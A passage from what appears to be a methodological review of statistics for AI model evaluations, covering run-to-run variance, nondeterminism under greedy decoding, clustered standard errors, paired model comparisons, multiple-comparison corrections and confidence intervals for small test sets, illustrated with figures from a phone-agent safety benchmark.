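For the fixed-set rate, more runs always reduce the standard error, and five runs cut it by 55% compared with one. For new cases the reduction has a limit, because the variance is (b + w/R)/N and more runs shrink only the w/R term. Zhou and colleagues call the largest possible factor of variance reduction, 1 + w/b, the variance ceiling. Across models, its median was 1.34 and its range 1.05 to 1.71, so even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new cases by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The ceiling was low because, on average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 79.7% of the cases.

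Miller had considered a more favourable hypothetical case, in which the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ceiling is then 3, and a second run removes a third of the variance. Zhou and colleagues measured ceilings well below 3, but they warn that their results apply to one benchmark at one fairly low temperature.

They also calculate how many runs are worth paying for when new problems cost money. On their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when a verified new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer. Their main reason for repeating runs, however, is to estimate w and b, since the fixed-set interval can't be calculated without them. Two or three runs are enough for that estimate.

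Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that when the same questions are hard for two models, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. The variation between runs is then usually larger than the variation in difficulty that remains, so averaging several runs helps these comparisons much more than Zhou and colleagues' ceiling suggests.

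All these formulas assume independent runs. If a provider stored its first answer and returned it four more times, w would appear to be zero. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that results depended on the order in which they had numbered the runs, but they acknowledge that this check can't detect stored answers or gradual changes in the service.

### When the fixed set is the right estimand

Wang accepts that only run-to-run variation matters to someone who cares about a specific set of questions, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. He thinks such cases are rare and argues that for most tests, people care about the underlying ability.

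In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) considers the fixed set of problems the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed collection such as a bank of exam questions. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty aren't sampling noise. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, every run gives exactly 50%, yet a method designed for randomly drawn problems would still report substantial uncertainty. Ye agrees that the wider population is the target when the problems stand in for other tasks, as they usually do in questions about how a training method affects a model's reasoning.

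Ye and Wang differ mainly over what a benchmark report is for. Ye addresses the problem of a company that must show a regulator how its model behaves on a prescribed list of prompts, while Wang addresses that of a reader who wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

Some intervals are hard to calculate even when the set of problems is treated as fixed. Ye studies quantities other than the average pᵢ, such as the share of problems a model could ever solve. One is a softened version of that share, in which a problem counts fully if its pᵢ is at least, say, 1% and proportionally less below that. The usual method, a *plug-in bootstrap*, replaces each pᵢ with the problem's observed success rate and recomputes the result on many random resamples of the problems. In Ye's simulations, its 95% intervals demonstrably fell short of 95% coverage in 41 of 135 settings. In tests using thousands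 of stored answers to real mathematics problems, the lowest coverage was 0% with 32 runs per problem, 2% with 128 and 70% with 512.

If a model's true probability of success on a problem is 0.5%, the problem should count as half. In 32 runs, the model has an 85% chance of failing every time, and the method then counts the problem as zero. If the model succeeds at least once, the observed success rate is at least 1 in 32, or 3.1%, and the problem counts fully. On average the problem counts as 0.15 instead of 0.5. Resampling the problems can't correct this because each resample contains the same error.

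The plain average doesn't have this bias, so Ye's result is no reason to distrust an ordinary fixed-set rate. The result matters when a safety report gives the share of prompts on which a model could ever comply. Ye offers intervals with guaranteed coverage for such questions, but they are conservative. In simulations, the underlying guarantee failed in at most 0.2% of draws, while the method allowed 5%. Ye shows that the data support only a lower bound on the share of cases with any chance of success.

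### Nondeterminism at temperature zero

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that w is often not zero even with greedy decoding, although the benchmark authors in the previous section who relied on greedy decoding would say that w is zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model adds many numbers to score each possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from text that includes the new token, so the outputs of two runs can become very different.

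According to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order of addition changes from one run to the next because the size of the *batch* changes. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how many other people are using the server. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the parallel threads of a graphics processor, whose order of execution can vary. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and calls it incomplete, noting that the operations a model normally uses give identical results when the inputs are identical.

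The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar feature in SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

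More recent work confirms that changing the batch can change the output, though it doesn't always. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight produced a different text, starting at token 58. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also attributes the effect to the order of summation, not to a random draw.

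Runs that produce different texts can still get the same score. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500. In the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation fell to 0 on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500. They advise evaluators to report several runs at a non-zero temperature with error bars, or to use the 32-bit format if they can do only one greedy run.

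Small differences between runs have more chance to grow when agents are tested, because each action affects what the agent sees next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a fixed set of 500 software repair tasks. They used two *scaffolds* (programs that let a model use tools) and two temperature settings, one of them zero. They ran each of the 12 configurations on the full set ten times, for 60,000 attempts. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

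Temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier. For Qwen3-32B on one scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 to 1.2 points at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search" and ended in a broken patch, while the other continued with "Let me check" and solved the task.

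Under the fixed-set formula, the largest possible run-to-run standard error for Devstral-2 at its recommended temperature, with a score of 63.5% on 500 tasks, is 2.2 points. The measured value was 1.1 points, which implies that within-case variance was about a quarter of the total, as in the middle row of the table for 684 cases. Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the other scaffold was close to its maximum, with a measured 1.8 points against 1.9, although a standard deviation from ten runs is imprecise.

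The score on a single task can vary much more between runs than the total score. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, describes an expense-claim task on which one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

Safety refusals change between runs at temperature 0 too. In Larsen's experiment, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the harmful requests got more than one label in five greedy runs. Some of these changes came from the AI judge, not the model being tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy reply still matched the repeated verdict 98.7% of the time.

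Greedy decoding therefore justifies leaving out a run-to-run error bar only when the evaluator also controls the software and hardware, or has checked that repeated runs agree. Someone who tests a commercial model over the internet usually can't choose the batch size or the processor. Even if five runs on one idle machine agree perfectly, a sixth on another machine may differ. Providers can also change a model or the system that runs it, as Zhou and colleagues note, and a standard error from one afternoon's runs doesn't account for such changes.

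### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Miller would advise against using temperature 0 to remove noise even if it removed all of it. Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", he gives two examples in which the model answers true-or-false questions with a single token.

In the first, the model's probabilities of answering each question correctly at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always picks the likelier answer, so probabilities above a half become 1 and those below become 0. This removes the run-to-run variation but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. More runs at temperature 1 could have averaged away the run-to-run variation, but they can't reduce the variance between questions. The increase matters to an evaluator who wants to generalise to new questions, but not to one who cares only about the fixed set.

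In the second example, both change. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 2/3. At temperature 0, three-quarters of them round up to 1 and the rest round down to 0, so the average rises to 3/4. The evaluator has measured a different quantity very precisely, and if users run the model at temperature 1, her figure is about 8 percentage points too high for them.

Bjarnason and colleagues found a larger shift in practice. On one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2's score on the same scaffold hardly changed, from 63.5% at temperature 0.2 to 63.8% at zero. An evaluator can't assume the shift will be small, and can't correct for it without running the model at both temperatures.

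Miller makes an exception for studies of the model at the new temperature. Otherwise he recommends running each question several times or, where the answer is a single token, reading the model's probability for that token. The second method gives pᵢ itself, so for a fixed test set it removes the run-to-run error without changing the estimand. It doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering or takes a series of actions, so it can't be used for most tests of agents.

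Fixing the *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random draws, is another way to get the same answer twice. LMSYS's software allows this at any temperature. Unlike changing the temperature, fixing the seed doesn't shift the average result, but Wang calls it brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. It also doesn't make a result more accurate. If Gemini's 62.0% came from a run with a fixed seed, the figure could be 1.9 points or more away from the fixed-set rate even if everyone who repeated the run got 62.0%.

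## Error bars for cases outside the test set

A phone maker choosing an agent uses PhoneSafety's 684 cases as evidence about cases that nobody tested. An error bar that covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same cases is usually too short for this purpose, because a different set of cases might have been harder or easier.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, takes this position. It argues that what matters is the average score over all possible questions, a "question universe", and not just over those in the benchmark. One model may have beaten another only because the benchmark happened to include questions that suited it.

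### Miller's standard error

Miller assumes a random, independent draw of n cases from the superpopulation. He writes the score on case i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's average score on that case over many runs and εᵢ is the chance departure from it in the recorded run. For a yes-or-no outcome, xᵢ is the probability pᵢ. The choice of cases makes xᵢ vary and the model's own randomness makes εᵢ vary. The two variances add up:

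Var(s̄) = ( Var(x) + E[σᵢ²] ) / n

Here σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ on case i, and E[σᵢ²] is its average over the superpopulation. These are the population versions of b, the variance between cases, and w, the variance between runs of the same case. A single run can't separate the two, but an error bar for the population rate needs only their sum, which the spread of the scores in one run already estimates. Miller's general formula is

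SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

With yes-or-no scores and a large n, this gives nearly the same result as √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). With partial credit, the shorter formula can be badly wrong. If a judge gave every reply a harm score of 0.5, the scores wouldn't vary at all, but the shorter formula would give the same error bar as for fair coin tosses. Miller points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the shorter formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

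For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 62.0%, the standard error is again 1.9 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of 58.4% to 65.6%. The 1.9 points, which was only the worst case for the fixed-set rate, is the estimated standard error for the population rate, regardless of how much of the variance comes from cases and how much from runs.

### Cases that share an app

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. But an agent that misreads one payment page in an app will probably misread the app's other payment pages too, so five cases from one app carry less information than five from different apps. Miller corrects for this clustering by adding a term to the variance:

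SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different cases i and j in the same cluster. A pair raises the variance if both scores are above average or both are below, and lowers it if one is above and the other below. When the cases in a cluster are unrelated, the pairs' contributions roughly cancel and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. When they always share an outcome, each cluster provides only as much information as a single observation.

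Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has school mathematics problems translated into ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Standard error if independent (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
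| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The formula becomes simpler if every cluster has m cases and any two scores in a cluster have the same correlation, ρ. Each of the n cases then has m − 1 partners, and each pair adds ρσ², where σ² is the variance of a single score. The total variance is

σ²/n + n(m − 1)ρσ²/n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the *design effect*, defined as the variance under cluster sampling divided by that of a simple random sample of the same size (Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues, 2020, *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*). Every cluster in MGSM has ten questions, so the standard-error ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28. The 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

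Tang and colleagues don't report how many cases each app supplied or how strongly outcomes within an app are correlated, so widening Gemini's interval requires assuming both. Spreading 684 cases evenly over 130 apps gives about five per app. A correlation of 0.3 is close to the figure for MGSM, and 0.1 is close to the one implied by RACE-H. The last row shows the result if a few large apps supplied most of the cases.

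| Assumed cases per app | Assumed correlation | Design effect | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.0 | 1.9 | 58.4% to 65.6% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 57.7% to 66.3% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 56.6% to 67.4% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 52.6% to 71.4% |

Clustering probably matters more for PhoneSafety's scores on ordinary phone tasks. The 7,168 steps in those tasks come from 304 recorded episodes, or nearly 24 per episode. Gemini's score of 62.9% has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points if the steps are independent, 1.0 if the correlation between steps in the same episode is 0.1, and 1.6 if it is 0.3.

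An evaluator may not notice dependence in the results. In a second version of Berk and Freedman's probation simulation, the officer treated each offender like the most similar of the last four. The correct standard error was about 60% larger than the textbook one, but the correlation between consecutive cases was only about 0.12. A researcher who didn't know how the officer made decisions would be unlikely to identify the pattern.

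### What a new test set would keep

Anthropic recommends clustering standard errors on the "unit of randomization", such as the passage in a reading test. A hand-built benchmark has no such unit, so the evaluator must decide what would stay the same if someone built another such benchmark.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of chance in leaderboard rankings, describes three ways to resample SWE-bench, whose programming tasks come from several code repositories. Resampling the tasks one by one treats them as independent draws. Resampling within each repository simulates a new benchmark with the same mix of repositories. Resampling whole repositories accounts for features, such as a shared codebase, that shift all the models' results on a repository's tasks together. In the study's tests, resampling whole repositories could change a model's rank.

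The same choice arises for PhoneSafety's five kinds of situation. Gemini acted safely in 150 of 192 cases with harmful instructions, 149 of 216 that called for checking with the user, 54 of 163 that tested whether it would exceed the user's authorisation, 50 of 77 with deceptive screens, and 21 of 36 with permission requests. These counts are enough to calculate three different standard errors for its overall rate of 62.0%.

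| What a new test set would contain | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 684 new cases, with the mix of situations left to chance | 1.9 |
| New cases of the same five kinds, in the same numbers | 1.7 |
| Five newly drawn kinds of situation | 8.5 |

If the five kinds are fixed, they are *strata*, and only the variation within each kind adds to the error. If the kinds are a sample, they are *clusters*, and the gap between 78% on harmful instructions and 33% on exceeding authorisation accounts for most of the error. Five clusters are too few for a reliable estimate, and Hirschauer and colleagues note that clustered standard errors can be too small when there are few clusters. They also warn that treating strata as clusters makes the reported error too large.

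Tang and colleagues chose cases to cover predetermined kinds of situation, so the error bar of 1.7 points suits a new test set built to the same plan. The error bar of 8.5 points is more relevant to kinds of risk that the plan left out, although the researchers didn't choose the five kinds at random either.

### NIST's comparison of 22 models

Keller and colleagues compared methods for both estimands using 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST published its summary of the results in February 2026, with charts of the intervals for GPQA-Diamond.

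The simplest method is Miller's formula for independent questions. For benchmark accuracy, NIST's version of the fixed-set rate, the formula's intervals were much wider than those from a method that counts only run-to-run variation. For generalized accuracy, NIST's version of the population rate, they were valid but the widest of the three kinds NIST compared. Running each question several times made the intervals narrower, and a statistical model of question difficulty made them narrower still. All the methods gave similar accuracy estimates.

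The statistical model is a *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, with p for the probability that a given AI model answers a given question correctly,

log( p / (1 − p) ) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and uses the answers of all 22 models to estimate the curve's spread. This narrows the intervals and gives a difficulty estimate for every question, which can expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the models' results.

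The statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The language models NIST tested averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on spotting invalid logic. Results on the table task varied more between questions and less between repeated answers than results on the logic task. For the same number of questions, repeated runs would therefore narrow the interval for new questions more on the logic task.

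NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages and perform well only "when well specified". A safety benchmark could easily break the bell-curve assumption, for instance by combining a block of crude requests that every model refuses with a block of elaborate attacks that usually succeed. An analyst can check the fitted model's assumptions in some ways and might well notice two blocks like these. But the checks use only the questions in the benchmark, so they can't show whether questions outside it follow the same curve.

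NIST also points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose each of two models always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, and one gets 130 of 200 questions right while the other gets 120. The first scores five points higher, and rerunning the benchmark would not change that. As estimates of accuracy on new questions, however, the scores have standard errors of 3.4 and 3.5 points. Treating the scores as independent gives an interval for the difference from about −4.5 to 14.5 points, which includes zero. Comparing the answers question by question would usually narrow the interval, but it would still reflect the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

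### Test sets that nobody drew at random

The main objection to all these intervals is that most safety benchmarks don't draw their cases at random. Some teams choose cases for coverage, as Tang and colleagues did, while others collect prompts that made an earlier model fail or use a language model to write the cases. According to Hirschauer and colleagues, a sample like this has "no sampling distribution and no random sampling error", so a standard error has no meaning. They still accept generalising from such a sample, but by scientific argument, without p-values or standard errors.

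Benchmark builders have a good reason not to sample at random. In PhoneSafety's main screening, about 6% of steps were candidates, so 700 random steps would have included only about 42 candidates. But the team could have collected every risky moment in its recordings and drawn test cases from those at random. The results would then have applied to a real population, though only to risky moments in sessions the team had planned.

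Miller assumes that the superpopulation exists. Berk and Freedman reject this unless the researcher can explain how the data arose and why the process would amount to a random draw. Hirschauer and colleagues are slightly more lenient. They accept a superpopulation when a fairly stable process produced the data and will continue, provided that the researcher defines the period.

For a benchmark, the most plausible process is the one that built it. If Tang and colleagues started again with new tasks and recordings, they would get a different 700 cases, and Miller's interval roughly indicates how much Gemini's rate would change. Anthropic makes a similarly modest claim, expecting conclusions to hold for a new evaluation whose questions have "the same difficulty distribution as the original". This is useful to know, because a lead that depends on a few lucky cases wouldn't survive the rebuilding.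 But the phone maker can't use the interval to estimate how often the agent will act safely on customers' phones, because nothing in the building process makes the benchmark's cases resemble the ones customers meet.

When a language model writes the test cases, they may be a real random sample. The population is then whatever the model would write from the same prompts, minus anything the team would filter out. This population is well defined, but few readers care about it for its own sake.

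An evaluator without a random sample can also assume *exchangeability*. This means that, before seeing the results, she has no reason to expect a tested case to turn out differently from an untested one. Suppose a team writes 1,400 scenarios and publishes the half whose file names come first alphabetically. If the names are unrelated to the content, the published half can be treated as a random sample of the 1,400.

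Exchangeability fails when the builders select for difficulty. Suppose a team runs an old model on 10,000 harmful prompts and keeps the 500 on which it behaved unsafely. If the old model always responds the same way, it will score 0% on those 500, even though it was safe on 95% of the original prompts. A rival model that was also safe on 95% of them, but failed on different ones, could score close to 100%. A standard error for either score would rest on the false assumption that the 500 prompts are typical, and the comparison between the models would also be wrong.

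A more cautious defence is that the interval shows the minimum uncertainty a reader should assume. *Statistical Intervals*, a handbook on calculating them, warns that without assurance that the data can be treated as a random sample, its methods might provide "merely a lower bound on the total uncertainty". On this reading, 62.0% ± 3.6 means that the rate in the wider population is uncertain by at least 3.6 points. This is probably the best general reason for printing the interval, because it discourages readers from making much of a two-point lead even under ideal assumptions.

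Treating 3.6 points as a minimum is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has two weaknesses. It doesn't show how much larger the total uncertainty is, and many readers will take 3.6 points as the total. The interval also isn't always a lower bound. With the five kinds of situation fixed, Gemini's standard error fell from 1.9 to 1.7 points, and a set chosen for balance may represent its population better than a random sample would. Berk and Freedman add that the textbook figure is also too large under negative dependence, where one outcome makes the opposite more likely in the next case.

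### A narrow interval around an unrepresentative rate

A subset of PhoneSafety shows how far off an interval can be. For a supplementary analysis, Tang and colleagues kept only the labeled cases from apps with at least three such cases, which left 214 cases from 37 apps. Gemini acted safely in 79.9% of them. If the team had published only these cases, Miller's formula would have given an interval of 74.5% to 85.3%. Allowing for clustering by app, with six cases per app and a correlation of 0.3, would have widened it to about 71.5% to 88.3%. Neither interval includes Gemini's score of 62.0% in the main analysis.

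Using the subset would also have reversed the ranking of Claude Opus 4.6 and Seed 2.0 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 leads by 74.3% to 61.7% on the subset but trails by 57.9% to 59.2% in the main analysis. This is probably because the subset consists largely of harmful instructions, as all eight models' rates on it are within about seven points of their rates on those cases.

More cases of the same sort would have made the interval more misleading. With 2,140 cases and the same rate, the simple interval would shrink to between 78.2% and 81.6%, and a reader would have even less reason to suspect that 62.0% was possible. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, says that larger item pools and tighter intervals reduce the error on the benchmark's own distribution. They don't help with generalizing to other task formats or to deployment.

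If the evaluator knows how common each type of risk is in actual use, they can reweight the results to match. Suppose that, of the risky moments customers meet, 50% tempt the agent to exceed its authorisation, 30% call for checking with the user, 10% are permission requests, 5% involve harmful instructions and 5% involve deceptive screens. Weighting Gemini's five rates by these invented shares gives a safe-action rate of 50.2%, with an interval of 45.8% to 54.6%. This interval lies entirely below the original one of 58.4% to 65.6%, which comes from the same 684 outcomes.

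The reweighted figure still depends on exchangeability within each kind of situation, and it can't cover situations missing from the test set. PhoneSafety's instructions and screens are in Chinese. When Tang and colleagues translated only the instructions into English for 200 cases, Gemini's safe-action rate fell from 62.5% to 47.0%, a drop that reweighting the Chinese results could not have predicted.

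## Comparing two models, small test sets and zero observed failures

On PhoneSafety, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 424 safe actions in 684 cases, and Seed 2.0 Pro came second with 405. Tang and colleagues report these counts without error bars. But an error bar on each score wouldn't show whether Gemini's lead would hold on other screens, which a phone maker choosing Gemini for its lead needs to know.

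### Overlapping intervals

If the cases are a random draw from a larger population, as Miller assumes, the 95% interval is 58.4% to 65.6% for Gemini and 55.5% to 62.9% for Seed. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that reading overlapping error bars by eye doesn't answer which model is best. Many readers would conclude from the overlap here that the data can't separate the two models.

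If two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is less than SE_A + SE_B. Gemini's and Seed's standard errors are both about 1.9 percentage points. Their 95% intervals would overlap until the scores were 7.3 points apart, but a gap of 5.2 points would be significant at the 5% level. Scores whose intervals don't overlap are therefore significantly different, but scores whose intervals overlap may be too.

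The two scores aren't independent, because both models were tested on the same cases. Some of the variation in case difficulty therefore cancels out of the difference between the scores, as Wang found.

### Paired differences and McNemar's test

To use the pairing, an evaluator compares the models case by case. Let b be the number of cases in which only Gemini acted safely and c the number in which only Seed did. The difference between the two rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

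SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Cases where both models get the same result affect the standard error only through n, the total number of cases. The standard error shrinks as the models disagree on fewer cases, which is why Anthropic recommends a paired test whenever two models answer the same questions.

*McNemar's test* applies the same idea to yes-or-no outcomes. If the two models are equally safe across the population, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The difference b − c then has variance b + c, so the lead measured in standard errors is

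z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level. Gemini leads by 19 cases, so b − c = 19, and z reaches 1.96 only if the two models' outcomes differ on at most 93 cases. If the outcomes were independent, they would differ on about 684 × (0.620 × 0.408 + 0.592 × 0.380) = 327 cases, and z would be about 1.05.

Tang and colleagues' tables give totals for each model but not b or c. Their breakdown by kind of situation does set a minimum for the number of cases on which the models disagreed. Gemini was safe in 36 more of the harmful-instruction cases than Seed, four more of the permission requests and one more of the cases that tested whether it would exceed its authorisation. Seed was safe in 20 more of the cases that called for checking with the user and two more of the deceptive screens. The models therefore disagreed on at least 63 cases.

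| Cases with different outcomes | Only Gemini safe | Only Seed safe | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 (the minimum) | 41 | 22 | 2.39 | 0.02 |
| 93 | 56 | 37 | 1.97 | 0.05 |
| 201 | 110 | 91 | 1.34 | 0.18 |
| 327 (independent outcomes) | 173 | 154 | 1.05 | 0.29 |

For the lead to be significant, the correlation between the two models' outcomes would have to be between about 0.72 and 0.81. That is possible but far from certain. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions.

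A test set can also be too small to detect a gap reliably. Kotawala calculates the number of shared cases needed for an 80% chance of a significant result:

N* = ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D / δ )²

where δ is the true gap and σ_D the standard deviation of the difference on a single case. A gap the size of Gemini's lead would need about 900 cases if the models disagreed as rarely as the breakdown allows, and about 4,900 if their outcomes were independent. PhoneSafety has too few cases on either assumption.

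Pairing can make a small gap easier to detect than a larger one. On MMLU-Pro, the top two models were 1.18 points apart, but their answers were so strongly correlated (0.92) that about 1,700 questions would be enough to detect the gap. The models in fifth and sixth place were 1.88 points apart, but their answers had a correlation of only 0.45, so detecting that gap would take 5,786 questions.

By this standard, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro were unresolved, as were 11 of 40 comparisons among five smaller models on four other tests. A gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors to count as resolved but only 1.96 to count as statistically significant, so an unresolved gap can still be significant. One of the 11 unresolved gaps was 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. Its p-value was 0.049 in the usual version of McNemar's test and 0.054 in the exact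 version, so it was significant at the 5% level only in the usual version.

Kotawala agrees with Tang and colleagues that McNemar's test treats the prompts as a sample, and that a gap "on exactly these items" is a fixed quantity that needs no test. McNemar's test is too strict for comparing two models' rates on a fixed set of prompts, because it counts lasting disagreements between the models as chance.

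A paired analysis also requires matching test conditions. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that control robot arms in simulated rooms. They gave models in the same group identical starting states, but their kitchen tests used two groups with separately chosen starting states, so they describe comparisons across those groups as unpaired.

### Many comparisons on one leaderboard

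PhoneSafety's eight models make 28 pairs. If all eight were equally safe and the 28 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. The tests aren't independent, because each model appears in seven of them, but the chance would still be far above 5%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that Miller's tools are built for comparing two models, and that applying them to every pair creates this problem.

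The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 28 tests, a difference needs a p-value below 0.0018, or a z of at least 3.12, to count as significant. Gemini's lead over Seed falls short because its z is at most 2.39.

Most of the other differences are significant, and we can show this without knowing how often the models disagreed. Gemini had 424 safe actions and MobileAgent 3.5 had 109, so they disagreed on at most 533 cases, and z is at least 315/√533, or 13.6. The same reasoning shows that at least 21 of the 28 pairs differ significantly after the correction, if the cases are independent. With a design effect of 2.2 for clustering by app, one of the values assumed in the previous section, 19 of these pairs still differ significantly. These differences separate the top three models from the other five, and Kimi 2.5 from the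 four below it.

*Holm's method* gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Arawjo considers basic corrections such as Bonferroni too cautious for AI evaluations, where comparisons share test items and their results are strongly correlated. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for these correlations, if there are at least 30 items.

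The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* has the looser aim of limiting the expected share of false findings among the differences reported as significant. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, every gap above five points remained significant under this method. The Bonferroni correction raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

An evaluator must also decide how many comparisons to correct for. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library, ranks nine models on the knowledge test MMLU and highlights the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking. It corrects for all 36 pairs because the software tested all of them. After this correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant.

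*Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (2025) allows comparing only neighbouring systems if the user ordered the systems before seeing any scores. Leaderboards don't meet this condition, because the scores determine which models are neighbours.

Kotawala's main count for MMLU-Pro corrects for the nine neighbouring pairs and leaves four unresolved. Correcting for all 45 pairs would leave five unresolved, because separating fifth from sixth place would then take about 12,400 questions. Clustering mattered more here, since six of the nine pairs were unresolved when Kotawala allowed for dependence between questions on the same subject, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

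### Small test sets

The standard interval, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this approximation is unsafe for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred cases. Small benchmarks are becoming more common because expert-written tasks are expensive. Large benchmarks also have small subsets, such as the 36 permission requests in PhoneSafety.

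Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes. They checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 cases, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. A direct calculation for the same design gives about 87% with 30 cases, 77% with ten and 50% with three.

These averages hide the situation that matters most for safety. Suppose an agent's true unsafe rate is 1% and an evaluator tests it on 100 cases. She has a 37% chance of seeing no unsafe actions, in which case her estimated standard error is zero and her interval runs from 0% to 0%. Overall, her nominal 95% interval has only a 63% chance of containing the true rate.

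Three alternatives avoid this problem. In their formulas, x is the number of unsafe actions in n cases, p̂ = x/n, and z = 1.96.

The *Wilson interval* includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the proposed true rate instead of the observed one. Solving for the two endpoints gives

( p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

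The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the rate at which x or more unsafe actions would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which x or fewer would. In terms of the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, these are

lower end = 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

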